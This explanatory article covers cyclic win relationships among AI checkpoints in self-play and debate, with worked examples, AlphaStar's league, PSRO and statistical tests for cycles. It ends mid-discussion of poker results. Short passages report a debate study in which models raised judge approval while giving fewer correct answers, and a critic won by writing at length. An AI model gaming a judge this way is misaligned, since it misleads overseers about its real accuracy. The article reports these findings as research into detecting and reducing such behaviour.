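# Non-transitive rankings in self-play and debate: is there a best checkpoint?

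## What does it mean for checkpoints to beat each other in a circle?

A ranking is non-transitive when it goes in a circle, as when B beats D, D beats C, and C beats B. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. The same thing can happen among *checkpoints*, the copies of a single AI model that developers save at intervals during training. The last checkpoint is not always the best one to keep, so developers commonly choose one by making the checkpoints compete and keeping the winner. If the results form a circle, there is no obvious winner.

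Checkpoints naturally compete when training is itself a contest. In *self-play*, a model learns by playing against itself or earlier copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the method through Go, chess, poker and video games. The rules of a board game determine who has won. Questions in ordinary language have no such rules, so *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a judge instead. Two models receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said more true and useful things. That model wins and the other loses.

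In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", two models argue over where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without knowing about passports. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In more recent experiments, the judge is often another model, usually weaker than the debaters.

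With an answer key, developers could choose a checkpoint without contests by giving every checkpoint the same exam and keeping the one with the highest score. But *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that once self-play has taken agents far beyond human level, only other such agents can really test them. In debate, the problem is that some tasks have no answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives summaries of very long documents and open-ended research as examples of tasks where nobody has a list of correct answers, so a developer cannot easily measure accuracy and use it to pick a checkpoint. In both cases, developers have to rely on the record of which checkpoints beat which.

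### Four checkpoints and their results

Suppose a developer saves four checkpoints in the order A, B, C, D and has every pair play enough matches that chance doesn't affect the results. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the share of matches that the row checkpoint wins against the column checkpoint.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 30% | 20% | 5% |
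| B | 70% | – | 40% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 60% | – | 40% |
| D | 95% | 30% | 60% | – |

A table like this is a *win-rate matrix*. Every pair appears in it twice, because B's 70% against A is also A's 30% against B. (Where a game allows draws, a draw usually counts as half a win for each side.)

The *margin* is the win rate minus one half. B's margin over A is +0.20, A's margin over B is −0.20, and an even match has a margin of zero. Some authors use the win rate minus the loss rate instead, which doubles every margin but does not change any conclusions.

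Results are *transitive* if, whenever one competitor beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. The results among A, B and C alone are transitive, because C beats B, B beats A, and C beats A. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter definition, in which a game is transitive only if each competitor has a rating such that the result of any match equals the difference between the two ratings. A, B and C also meet this definition, since ratings of 0 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.30 for C give all three margins exactly.

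The next checkpoint, D, beats C by 0.10, so its natural place on this scale is 0.40. But D loses to B by 0.20, whereas a developer who had run only the match against C would expect D to beat B by 0.20.

This is a *cycle*, a set of competitors in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Here B beats D (70%), D beats C (60%) and C beats B (60%). A is outside the cycle and loses to all three. B, C and D form the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members all beat every competitor outside it. A developer who compared each new checkpoint only with the one before it would have missed the cycle, since B beat A, C beat B and D beat C.

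Real training runs have produced something similar. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes three agents that self-play generated one after another in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and labels them by colour. Black beat red in 62% of games, and red beat blue in 54%. The third result, a 63% win, must be blue over black for the three to form a circle, but the paper's text gives it as red over black, which contradicts the 62%. Each pair played at least 100 games. Over 100 games, two equally strong agents would often produce a 54% result by luck, so the evidence that red is better than blue is weak.

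A *Condorcet winner* is a competitor that beats every other one head to head. The term comes from voting theory, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies it to AI agents, along with a weak version that also permits ties. The four checkpoints have no Condorcet winner of either kind, because A loses to all the others, B loses to C, C loses to D, and D loses to B.

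Removing B, C or D from the pool hides the cycle. Without B, D beats both remaining checkpoints and is the Condorcet winner. The winner is B if C is ‌missing, and C if D is missing. So a developer who had saved checkpoints slightly less often and missed one of these three would have found a clear best checkpoint, but which one would have depended on which was missing. In their 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

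Even when every competitor loses to another, there is an *equilibrium mixture*, a set of probabilities for choosing among them that no single opponent in the pool beats on average. In rock-paper-scissors it gives each move one third. Always playing rock against this mixture wins, loses and draws a third of the games each, and always playing paper or scissors does no better. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a mixture always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its weight on that competitor. B, C and D therefore have an equilibrium mixture too, with unequal weights because B's win over D is larger than the other two wins. Using it would mean drawing a checkpoint at random for each match, so it doesn't give us a single best checkpoint.

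*Exploitability* is how much an opponent trained specifically against a model can win from it. A player who always chooses rock is as exploitable as possible, since an opponent can choose paper every time. A player who chooses each move at random one-third of the time has an exploitability of zero. The matrix gives only a lower bound on a checkpoint's exploitability. B beats D by a margin of 0.20, but an opponent trained specifically against D might win by more.

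### Three things that "best" can mean

The best of the four checkpoints could mean the one that does best against the other saved checkpoints. The matrix holds all the data for this, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good record. Counting the opponents each checkpoint beats leaves B, C and D tied at two. Other summaries are the average win rate, the worst single result, or an Elo rating (one number per competitor, fitted so that rating differences predict win rates). Any such summary describes a checkpoint's standing in this particular pool. Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues ran tournaments between saved checkpoints in *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018), and they say that their win rates are meaningful only within the tournament that produced them.

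The best checkpoint could also be the one that holds up best against any possible opponent, including ones nobody has trained yet. That depends on its exploitability, and results from a pool can be badly misleading about it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent by a standard reinforcement-learning method to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. The agent was about as exploitable as a player that picks its moves at random. An ideal opponent could have taken 4.78 from it, summed over the two seats, or about 2.4 a game, and the corresponding sum for the random player is 4.74. Yet when the agent played a much stronger program, it lost by an average of 0.72 a game, which would suggest it was only moderately weaker.

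The error can also make an agent look stronger than it is. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed opponents reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves. One remedy is to train a separate agent to attack a frozen checkpoint, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes for Solly, an AI that learned liar's poker by self-play. Exploitability alone doesn't measure strength, though. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns every game, even though most people would prefer the strong program.

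Finally, a developer may want the checkpoint that is best at the task the contest stands in for. In chess that task is winning, but in debate the developer wants correct answers, and a win shows only that the judge found one side more convincing. Kenton and colleagues could compare correctness with the judge's approval because they worked on mathematics problems with known answers, which they used only for measurement and not for training. In their comparison runs, where a model presented solutions to the judge with no opponent to contradict it, the judge's approval kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. Choosing among those checkpoints by approval would have selected a late one that gave fewer correct answers than an earlier one.

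These questions can have different answers. A loses to every other checkpoint in the matrix above, but it could still answer correctly more often than the other three. That would be surprising.

### When the two players have different jobs

So far any checkpoint could play either side, but in many contests each checkpoint has a fixed role. In the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, a *generator* wrote a solution to a problem, a *critic* argued that the solution was wrong, and a weaker model judged. Critics never play each other, so we can compare them only by their results against generators. Suppose there are two generators and two critics, and each cell shows how often the critic wins.

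| | against generator 1 | against generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Critic 2 | 40% | 60% |

Critic 1 does better than critic 2 against generator 1 and worse against generator 2. If the two critics' rows were drawn as lines on a chart, they would cross. Non-transitivity takes the form of this *crossing* in a game with two roles. With these numbers, the checkpoints also beat each other in a circle. Critic 1 beats generator 1, generator 1 beats critic 2, critic 2 beats generator 2, and generator 2 beats critic 1.

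The order of two critics can depend on the generator even when no checkpoints beat each other in a circle. Suppose critic 1 won 90% of its debates against one generator and 70% against another, while critic 2 won 80% against both. The critics would win every pairing, so there could be no circle, but critic 1 would be better against the first generator and critic 2 against the second. When one role is easier than the other, a win rate above 50% has no special significance. Before Kenton and colleagues put a word limit on the critic, it won on almost all prompts by writing at length, which the judge tended to favour. In a game that lopsided, we couldn't tell which critic is better by counting who beats whom. We would have to compare the critics' win rates against the same generator.

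Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) use the same algebra for agents facing tasks as for players facing opponents. Here, the critics are the agents and the generators are the tasks. If the results contain no cyclic part, each score equals the critic's skill minus the generator's difficulty, so one critic's lead over another is the same against every generator. In the table, critic 1 leads by 20 percentage points against generator 1 and trails by 20 against generator 2, so no pair of skills can reproduce both results. A lead that shrank from 20 points to 5 would also break the formula, but it would not be a crossing, because the critics would keep their order.

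Olsson and colleagues built a grid of this kind from a real training run of an image model. In this model, a generator produces fake pictures and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers matched each of 20 saved generators against each of 20 saved discriminators, and the generators' average win rates tracked training progress about as well as an independent score of image quality. So a two-role grid can be orderly enough to be useful, though averaging over 20 opponents would also hide any crossing between individual ones.

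Kenton and colleagues matched generator and critic checkpoints that were at most 5% of the training run apart. Against a fixed critic, later generators won more often through roughly the first 40% of training. Against a fixed generator, later critics did better through roughly the first 25%. Both patterns then became irregular, with no clear cycling. But because the grid covers only close neighbours, it could miss a cycle like the one in the four-checkpoint example, where matches between neighbours look orderly and the match between B and D, two saves apart, closes the circle.

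## Why can self-play improve at every step and still go round in a circle?

In self-play, a developer trains a copy of a model until the copy beats the original, then repeats the process with the copy as the new original. After enough rounds, the developer stops and keeps the latest version. Many systems run this process continuously, so the model plays its current self and each small update counts as a round.

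The opponent has to keep changing because the learner learns little from a weak one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if win rates follow Elo ratings, a model learns almost nothing from more games against an opponent it already beats almost every time, since a small improvement barely changes its win rate. A recent copy is always about as strong as the learner, so games against it stay informative.

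Each round of self-play shows only that the new version beats the last one, but the developer wants a version that beats all the earlier ones too. This works only if the results are transitive, so that a version that beats the last one also beats those before it. If they aren't, the learner can get better against one opponent while getting worse against another, and a long series of improvements can produce no overall progress.

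### The part of a game that goes in a circle

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. In the transitive part, every result is the difference between two ratings. In the cyclic part, each competitor's results average zero over all opponents, so its wins against some are offset by losses to others.

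We can split the results among B, C and D into a rating for each checkpoint and a remainder. A checkpoint's rating is its average margin in this pool of three, counting a match against itself as zero, so B is rated 0.033, C 0 and D −0.033. These ratings explain little of the results. Subtracting the difference in ratings from each match's margin leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which C beats B, D beats C and B beats D, each by 0.133.

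From B to C and from C to D, each new checkpoint beat the one before it by 0.10, yet its rating fell by 0.033. The cyclic part supplied the whole of each win and more. (Adding A to the pool changes the ratings. D then comes out slightly ahead of B and C, because it beats A so heavily.)

The *disc game*, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w, where the subscripts mark the two coordinates. An agent beats every opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those less than half a turn clockwise. The winner's score is largest when the two are a quarter turn apart, and grows with each agent's distance from the centre.

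Suppose self-play starts from a point on the rim and finds the best reply in every round. The best reply to any agent is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from it, so the learner moves a quarter turn each round and is back where it started after four. Every version beats the one before it by the largest possible score. But the fourth version ties with the second and loses to the first by the same margin. The agent at the exact centre ties with everyone, so no opponent can exploit it, but self-play never reaches it.

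Balduzzi and colleagues say that cycles often arise in games, such as poker and the video game StarCraft, where the players move at the same time or cannot see everything.

### Promotion gates

Some developers add a *promotion gate* to the loop. A new checkpoint replaces the current best one only if it wins more than a set share of their matches. With a threshold of 55%, B passes by winning 70% against A, C passes by winning 60% against B, and D passes by winning 60% against C. D is now the best checkpoint by the gate's rule, but it wins only 30% of its matches against B.

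*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games. Its training included a gate of this kind, in which each new checkpoint played 400 games against the current best and took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of them. The threshold guards against luck, since a checkpoint only as strong as the current best would pass about one time in fifty. But it doesn't guard against cycles, because all 400 games are against the same opponent. Playing more of them wouldn't show how the checkpoint does against older ones.

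DeepMind dropped the gate in AlphaZero, the successor that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaZero's training games always came from the latest version of a single network. It still reached superhuman strength, so self-play can work in such games without a gate.

A stricter gate could require a new checkpoint to beat every earlier one. It would then reject D, which loses to B, and keep C, even though D beats C. But if the same three checkpoints had arrived in the order C, D, B, this gate would have kept D. So the stricter rule detects the cycle, but the checkpoint it keeps depends on the order of arrival.

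### The latest policy and the average policy

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest *policy* (its way of playing) goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each policy loses every game to the next one. But averaged over a full cycle, the policies play each move a third of the time, which is the game's equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit the average.

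This works out neatly because the three moves are symmetrical. A learner that circled through B, C and D, which are not symmetrical, would spend a third of its time on each, and B would beat that average by 0.033. Each of the three breaks even against the equilibrium mixture, which is 25% B, 50% C and 25% D.

*Fictitious self-play* reaches the equilibrium in the unequal case too. In each round, the learner trains against the average of all its earlier policies instead of the latest one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* cites the result that this average converges to an equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

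The latest policy may not converge even when the average does. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, then always plays the best reply to all its past moves, keeping its current move when there is a tie. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times and paper twelve times, and the runs keep getting longer. After 1,306 rounds it has played rock 31% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 36%. An opponent can gain little against that average, since the best reply, rock, would win 36% of games and lose 33%. But the player's policy in the last of those rounds was to play scissors, and an opponent who knew this would win every game against it.

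So the last checkpoint may be the wrong thing to keep. What converges is the mixture, and a developer who wants to use it has to save all the checkpoints. (Averaging the checkpoints' weights into a single network would not, in general, give the same behaviour.)

An experiment by Balduzzi and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They used Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The final agent from self-play did worse than the populations of agents produced by three more elaborate methods. But when the researchers kept every agent from self-play and used the best mixture of them, the mixture slightly outperformed two of the three methods. In their second game, the mixture still came last, but by a smaller margin than the final agent had.

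Other methods are designed to make the latest policy itself converge. Zhang and colleagues outline one, regularised Nash dynamics, which changes the rewards to penalise the learner for moving away from a reference policy. Training continues until the policy stops changing, and that policy becomes the next reference.

The disc game shows why this can work. With small updates and no penalty, the learner always moves at right angles to the line from it to the centre, so it circles. A penalty that pulls it towards a fixed reference point turns the circle into an inward spiral, and the learner comes to rest closer to the centre than the reference point was. If that resting point becomes the new reference and the process repeats, the learner ends up at the centre.

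This works only if the players' interests are strictly opposed, the updates are small compared with the pull toward the reference, and the reference keeps moving. If the reference is fixed, the learner converges to the equilibrium of the altered game, and that policy may still be exploitable in the original game.

### Training against past opponents

The more common remedy is to change which opponents the learner plays against. Suppose the developer trains a fifth checkpoint, starting from D. The table shows how often the learner would play each saved checkpoint under four methods.

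| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fictitious self-play | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 3% | 42% | 24% | 30% |
| Response to the equilibrium mixture | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Under plain self-play, the learner only has to beat D. It could do that by going back to B's way of playing, which would complete the circle. The other methods make this less rewarding because the opponents also include C, which beats B.

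In *prioritised* fictitious self-play, the learner meets its hardest opponents more often. An opponent that the learner beats at a rate x gets a weight f(x), and the chance of meeting it is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Zhang and colleagues give f(x) = (1 − x)^p as one choice, where p is a positive number. The table uses p = 1. D wins 95% against A, 30% against B, 60% against C and 50% against itself, so the weights are 0.05, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.50. A larger p would concentrate training even more on B. Another choice, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents about as strong as the learner.

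The last row of the table is the simplest form of *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. An oracle here is any training procedure that returns a strong reply to given opponents. The developer plays all the saved checkpoints against each other, computes the equilibrium mixture, trains a new checkpoint against that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. B, C and D all break even against their mixture and A loses to it, so a new checkpoint that beats the mixture must do something that none of the four does. The drawback is that the number of matches grows with the square of the number of checkpoints.

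Zhang and colleagues work through PSRO on rock-paper-scissors. The pool starts with rock, so the first reply is paper. The equilibrium mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the next reply is scissors. The equilibrium mixture of all three is one third each, which solves the game.

A pool can reach the equilibrium while there is still much to learn about the game. PSRO then stops finding new agents, because none can beat the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant for such cases, in which each agent in the mixture trains only against opponents that it already beats or ties with. This restriction is meant to keep the agents varied, since training rock to do better against paper would make it more like scissors. The variant outperformed the other methods in both of their test games.

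Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) compared several of these methods in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. Their agents played ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors and remembered the last three rounds. The researchers saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and had every pair play each other 30 times. Ideally, every checkpoint would beat all the earlier ones.

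Under plain self-play, checkpoints beat their immediate predecessors but alternated between winning and losing against older ones. When opponents came from the more recent half of past checkpoints, the learner usually beat those opponents but lost to slightly older ones. Drawing opponents evenly from all past checkpoints came close to the ideal.

The researchers worried that this last method favoured very old opponents, since a checkpoint saved early is available for more of the training. When they gave recent checkpoints more weight, the cycles came back, which suggests that frequent matches against old checkpoints had been preventing them.

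PSRO did worse than sampling evenly from the whole history. Checkpoints after the 37th lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and checkpoint 34 had the largest share of the final equilibrium mixture. Each result comes from a single training run, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as representative of many. Thirty games are too few to tell close opponents apart, so the broad patterns are more reliable than the result of any one pairing.

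### AlphaStar's league

The best-known attempt to prevent cycles in a large system was in the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. In the game, two players build economies and armies in real time, and neither sees everything the other does. Each chooses one of three races that play very differently. Vinyals and colleagues describe a vast space of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

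Training began with imitation of human games, which alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked players. DeepMind then trained 12 agents together in what it called a league. They had three different roles:

- The three *main agents*, one for each race, played against their current selves and against past players from the whole league. They met past players by prioritised fictitious self-play, so they spent more time on the ones that beat them.
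- The three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents. Their purpose was to find weaknesses, which the main agents then had to fix.
- The six *league exploiters* also met past players from the whole league by a similar prioritised method. Their purpose was to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league as a permanent opponent. DeepMind also periodically reset the exploiters to the agent trained on human games, so that they would look for new weaknesses. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 players.

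DeepMind fielded the main agents, which it had trained to be robust from the start, rather than choosing agents by ranking those 900 players. The exploiters were there to improve the main agents. DeepMind entered the main agents in anonymous online games against humans after 27 and 44 days of league training, and also tested the imitation-trained agents from before the league began. The final versions reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players.

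This way of choosing avoids having to name the best of 900, but it assumes that the latest main agents have not become weaker. Vinyals and colleagues checked this by computing the equilibrium mixture of all the players in the league at different times, and found that most of the weight was on recent players. For example, one player that joined on day 20 was in the mixture for five days before newer agents completely dominated it. They took this as a sign that training was not cycling.

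A smaller experiment, with one map and one pairing of races, compared ways of choosing opponents. The researchers recorded each learner's win rate against whichever of its past versions it beat least often, and averaged this over training. Plain self-play had a high Elo rating but averaged only 46% on this test, while the methods that used past opponents averaged about 70%. So a learner with a high rating was typically losing to at least one of its earlier versions. The main agents still trained partly by plain self-play because it is fast.

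AlphaStar played online under anonymous accounts, so the results don't show how well it would hold up against people who could study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test does not measure how exploitable AlphaStar is over repeated games. Later researchers found that some uncommon counter-strategies worked against the main agent.

A league can also fall short if its members are too similar, because training against past opponents only protects a learner against strategies that some member of the league has found. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a re-creation with one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The agent kept improving, but the league's strategies were much less varied and the league was weaker than the developers wanted.

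### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how cycles depend on the number of past opponents. It used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which two or more short programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code, and its goal is to make them crash while it keeps running.

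The language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. In each round, an evolutionary search tested many variants and kept the one that did best in a battle against earlier champions. The researchers varied the history, meaning the number of earlier champions in the battle. With a history of one, each new warrior faced only the previous champion, as in plain self-play. With a history of ten, it faced all the earlier champions in the run. They did 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior.

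Kumar and colleagues looked for cycles by counting the groups of three champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. One champion beat another if it scored better on average over 20 one-on-one simulations with random starting positions. Across all runs, there were 77% fewer cycles with a history of ten than with a history of one. They don't report the totals, or how many cycles could have come from luck in close matches. Still, the direction agrees with what Hernandez and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors.

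Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. At every history length, including one, later champions on average beat or tied with more of these warriors than earlier champions did. Even the runs with the most cycles were therefore still improving against outside opponents, so a cycle among checkpoints is not enough to show that training has stopped working.

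## How often do real systems show cycles, and how are they told from noise?

Luck alone can produce an apparent cycle. Suppose three equally strong checkpoints play each other, and whichever wins more games in a pairing counts as the winner. Each of the three pairings can go either way, so there are eight equally likely outcomes. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, and the other six put the checkpoints in order. So three equally strong checkpoints appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time.

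Playing more games shrinks the margins between equal checkpoints but doesn't lower this share, because one side nearly always finishes slightly ahead. After 10,000 games per pair, the typical margin is about half a percentage point, and a cycle made of margins that small has no practical importance.

Among ten checkpoints there are 120 groups of three. If all ten are equally strong, each group has a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle, so the average number of cycles is 30. (The groups share matches, but averages still add up.)

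*Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that statisticians count cycles of three because any longer cycle contains one. Kendall and Smith proposed this count as a measure of non-transitivity in 1940. It can be calculated from each competitor's number of wins. In a group of three without a cycle, exactly one member beats both of the others, so a competitor with w wins is at the top of w(w − 1)/2 such groups. In the four-checkpoint example, B, C and D have two wins each, so each is at the top of one group. The remaining one of the four groups is the cycle. With ten competitors, the count can't exceed 40, so the 30 that luck produces on average among equals is three-quarters of the maximum.

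Real competitors are rarely equal in strength, which makes accidental cycles less common but doesn't eliminate them. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) reports that 12.4% of the groups of three it examined in men's tennis were cycles, and 13.9% in women's. These rates are about half the rate for equal players, but they don't show that any of the cycles were real. By default, a single earlier match was enough to count one player as better than another. Suppose the best of three players beats the second 73% of the time, the second beats the third 73% of the time, and the best beats the third 88% of the time. Ratings fit these probabilities almost perfectly, yet single matches between the three would form a cycle 13% of the time.

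### How many games it takes

A developer who sees C beat B wants to know whether C is really better. Between equal checkpoints, C's share of the wins over n games has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To be fooled only 5% of the time, the developer should call C better only if its share exceeds one half by 1.645 of these standard deviations. If C's true win rate is 60%, its share will pass this bar 80% of the time when 0.60 lies 0.84 standard deviations above the bar. (The standard deviation is now 0.49/√n.) This gives

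0.10 = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.49)/√n,

so √n is about 12.3 and n is about 150. For a true win rate of 55%, the left side is 0.05 and n is about 620. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of games.

Three checkpoints form a cycle only if all three results are right. If any one of them actually goes the other way, the checkpoints have a clear order and one of them is the best. Testing each result at the 5% level keeps the risk of declaring a false cycle among three given checkpoints at 5% or less, but the developer will miss a real cycle if any one of the three tests fails to establish its result. With 150 games per pair, the developer would establish C's win over B and D's win over C 80% of the time each, and B's 70% win over D almost always, so the chance of establishing all three is only 64%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 210 games per pair. The last column of the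 table gives the corresponding numbers for cycles with three equal win rates.

| True win rate | Games to establish one win | Games per pair to establish a cycle of three such wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 56 |
| 60% | 150 | 240 |
| 55% | 620 | 960 |

Much published evidence falls far short of this. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) compares language models at five board games, decides each pairing by a best-of-three rule, and reports cycles among the winners. Matches this short can hardly separate a real cycle from luck, because B, C and D would form a cycle in about 36% of trials and three equal checkpoints would do so in 25%.

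The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. If both checkpoints are deterministic, they will play the same game every time, and 600 games will provide no more information than one. Developers can avoid this by varying the opening position or, in a debate, the question.

### Resampling and formal tests

The simplest check on a cycle is the *bootstrap*. The developer draws games at random from the record, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new record is as long as the original. The developer then works out who beats whom in the new record, and repeats the whole process perhaps a thousand times. If B, C and D had played 100 games per pair with the win rates in the matrix, the cycle would appear in about 95% of the resampled records. With 20 games per pair at the same win rates, it would appear in only 54%.

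That 54% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bootstrap treats the observed win rates as the true ones, and any luck in the original record carries over into the resamples. Even a cycle that arose entirely by luck among equally strong checkpoints would appear in about 42% of resamples on average.

A more formal method adds up the margins around the circle. If ratings explained the results perfectly, the sum would be zero, as it is for A, B and C (0.20 + 0.10 − 0.30). For B, C and D, the sum is 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) divides this sum by a factor that depends on the number of games in each pairing, which shows whether the sum is larger than chance would explain. With 20 games per pair, 0.40 is a little over two standard errors.

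This test needs far fewer games than establishing each win separately, but a sum above zero shows only that the results have a cyclic part, which can exist without a cycle. If the first of three checkpoints beat the second, the second beat the third, and the first beat the third, each 70% of the time, the sum would be 0.20 even though the order would be clear. Raw win rates can also make the sum positive when there is no cyclic part, because they can't go above 100%. If Elo ratings predict 90% wins for the first checkpoint against the second and for the second against the third, they predict about 99% for the first against the third, so the sum is 0.31 even when the ratings fit the results exactly. Using the logarithm of the odds instead of the win rate fixes this.

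Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, extend the idea to a whole pool. They find the best-fitting rating for each competitor and add up the squared differences between the results and the ratings' predictions, giving more weight to pairs that met more often. In their simulations, this test detected cyclic structure much more often than tests based on Kendall and Smith's count. They designed it mainly for numerical results, such as points in basketball, and found persistent cyclic structure among NBA teams.

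They also prove that their tests can't detect anything unless some of the matches form a closed loop, so playing each checkpoint only against the one before it is never enough, however many games each pair plays.

Most tests assume that the results are transitive and look for evidence that they aren't. When such a test finds nothing, it may be because there were too few games. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails somewhere and requires evidence that it holds. This condition means that if A wins at least half its games against B, and B wins at least half against C, then A wins at least half against C.

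It works by going round each group of three and noting the three win rates. In a cycle they are all at least 50%, or all at most 50%. For A, B and C they are 30% (A against B), 40% (B against C) and 80% (C against A). To turn this into a cycle, we would have to move the first two up to 50% or the third down to 50%. Moving a win rate x to 50% has a cost, which measures how much worse it would then fit the data:

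2n[x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)],

where n is the number of games per pair. Raising the first two costs about 0.20n in total, and lowering the third costs about 0.39n. The test takes the cheapest such change over all groups of three. If that is above 4.23, the developer can conclude at the 5% level that the results are transitive. For A, B and C alone, about 21 games per pair would be enough if the observed win rates matched the matrix. With D in the pool, the cost is zero, since B, C and D already form a cycle, and no number of games would give a cost above 4.23.

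With enough games per pair, the test's error rate is 5% for any number of competitors, and it stayed close to 5% in Toyoda's simulations with up to 15. The test requires every pair to play the same number of games.

### Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent set of matches between language models. The paper describes a public platform run by Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The researchers had leading models from five developers, as of February 2026, play chess, poker and Werewolf. The rules of each game decide the result, so no judge is involved. In each game, every pair of models met under the same conditions.

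The chess study was large, but it had too few games per pair to rank closely matched models reliably. Each pair played 40 games, which is enough to show that a model with a 70% win rate is stronger than its opponent, but would show this for a 60% win rate only about a third of the time. Most pairings were more lopsided than that, because the ratings covered a range of over 1,300 Elo points. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by only 28 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54% and would take almost a thousand games to confirm. The two swapped places when the researchers repeated the tournament from 20 set openings, which they did partly because the models kept choosing the same opening.

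Werewolf is a party game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate six villagers, who talk and vote to find them. Eight models played 31,472 games. One model counted as beating another if it scored higher than the other in more games than it scored lower. The full set of games contained no cycles, and 1,000 bootstrap samples of the same size averaged 0.047 cycles each. With samples of 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.05.

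This is how cycles caused by noise should behave, since a real cycle would become clearer with more games. An accidental cycle appears when a model beats another one two or more places above it while the results in between stay the same. If two adjacent models swap places, the result is still a ranking. In Werewolf, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came second, third and fourth, with ratings of 124, 122 and 110. On the usual Elo scale, the gap between second and fourth corresponds to a 52% win rate for Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Opus 4.5 could easily come out ahead in a short run of games.

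The Werewolf comparison averages over roles and teammates. A model could be good at exposing one particular opponent when that opponent is a werewolf but play poorly against it otherwise, and the totals would not show this.

Ten models played two-player Texas hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands in episodes of 100, and played every sequence of deals twice, swapping cards the second time. The models could see every earlier hand in an episode, including the opponent's cards, so they had a chance to adapt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report both the chips won and the share of matches won, and these measures sometimes give different results.

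GPT-5.2 won at least 57% of its matches against every opponent, so it is the Condorcet winner. GPT-5 mini came last by chips, losing an average of 95 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. But it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. If each episode counts as a match, each pair played 200 matches. Over 200 matches between equal players, a given player would almost never win 65%, but would win at least 55% about 9% of the time.

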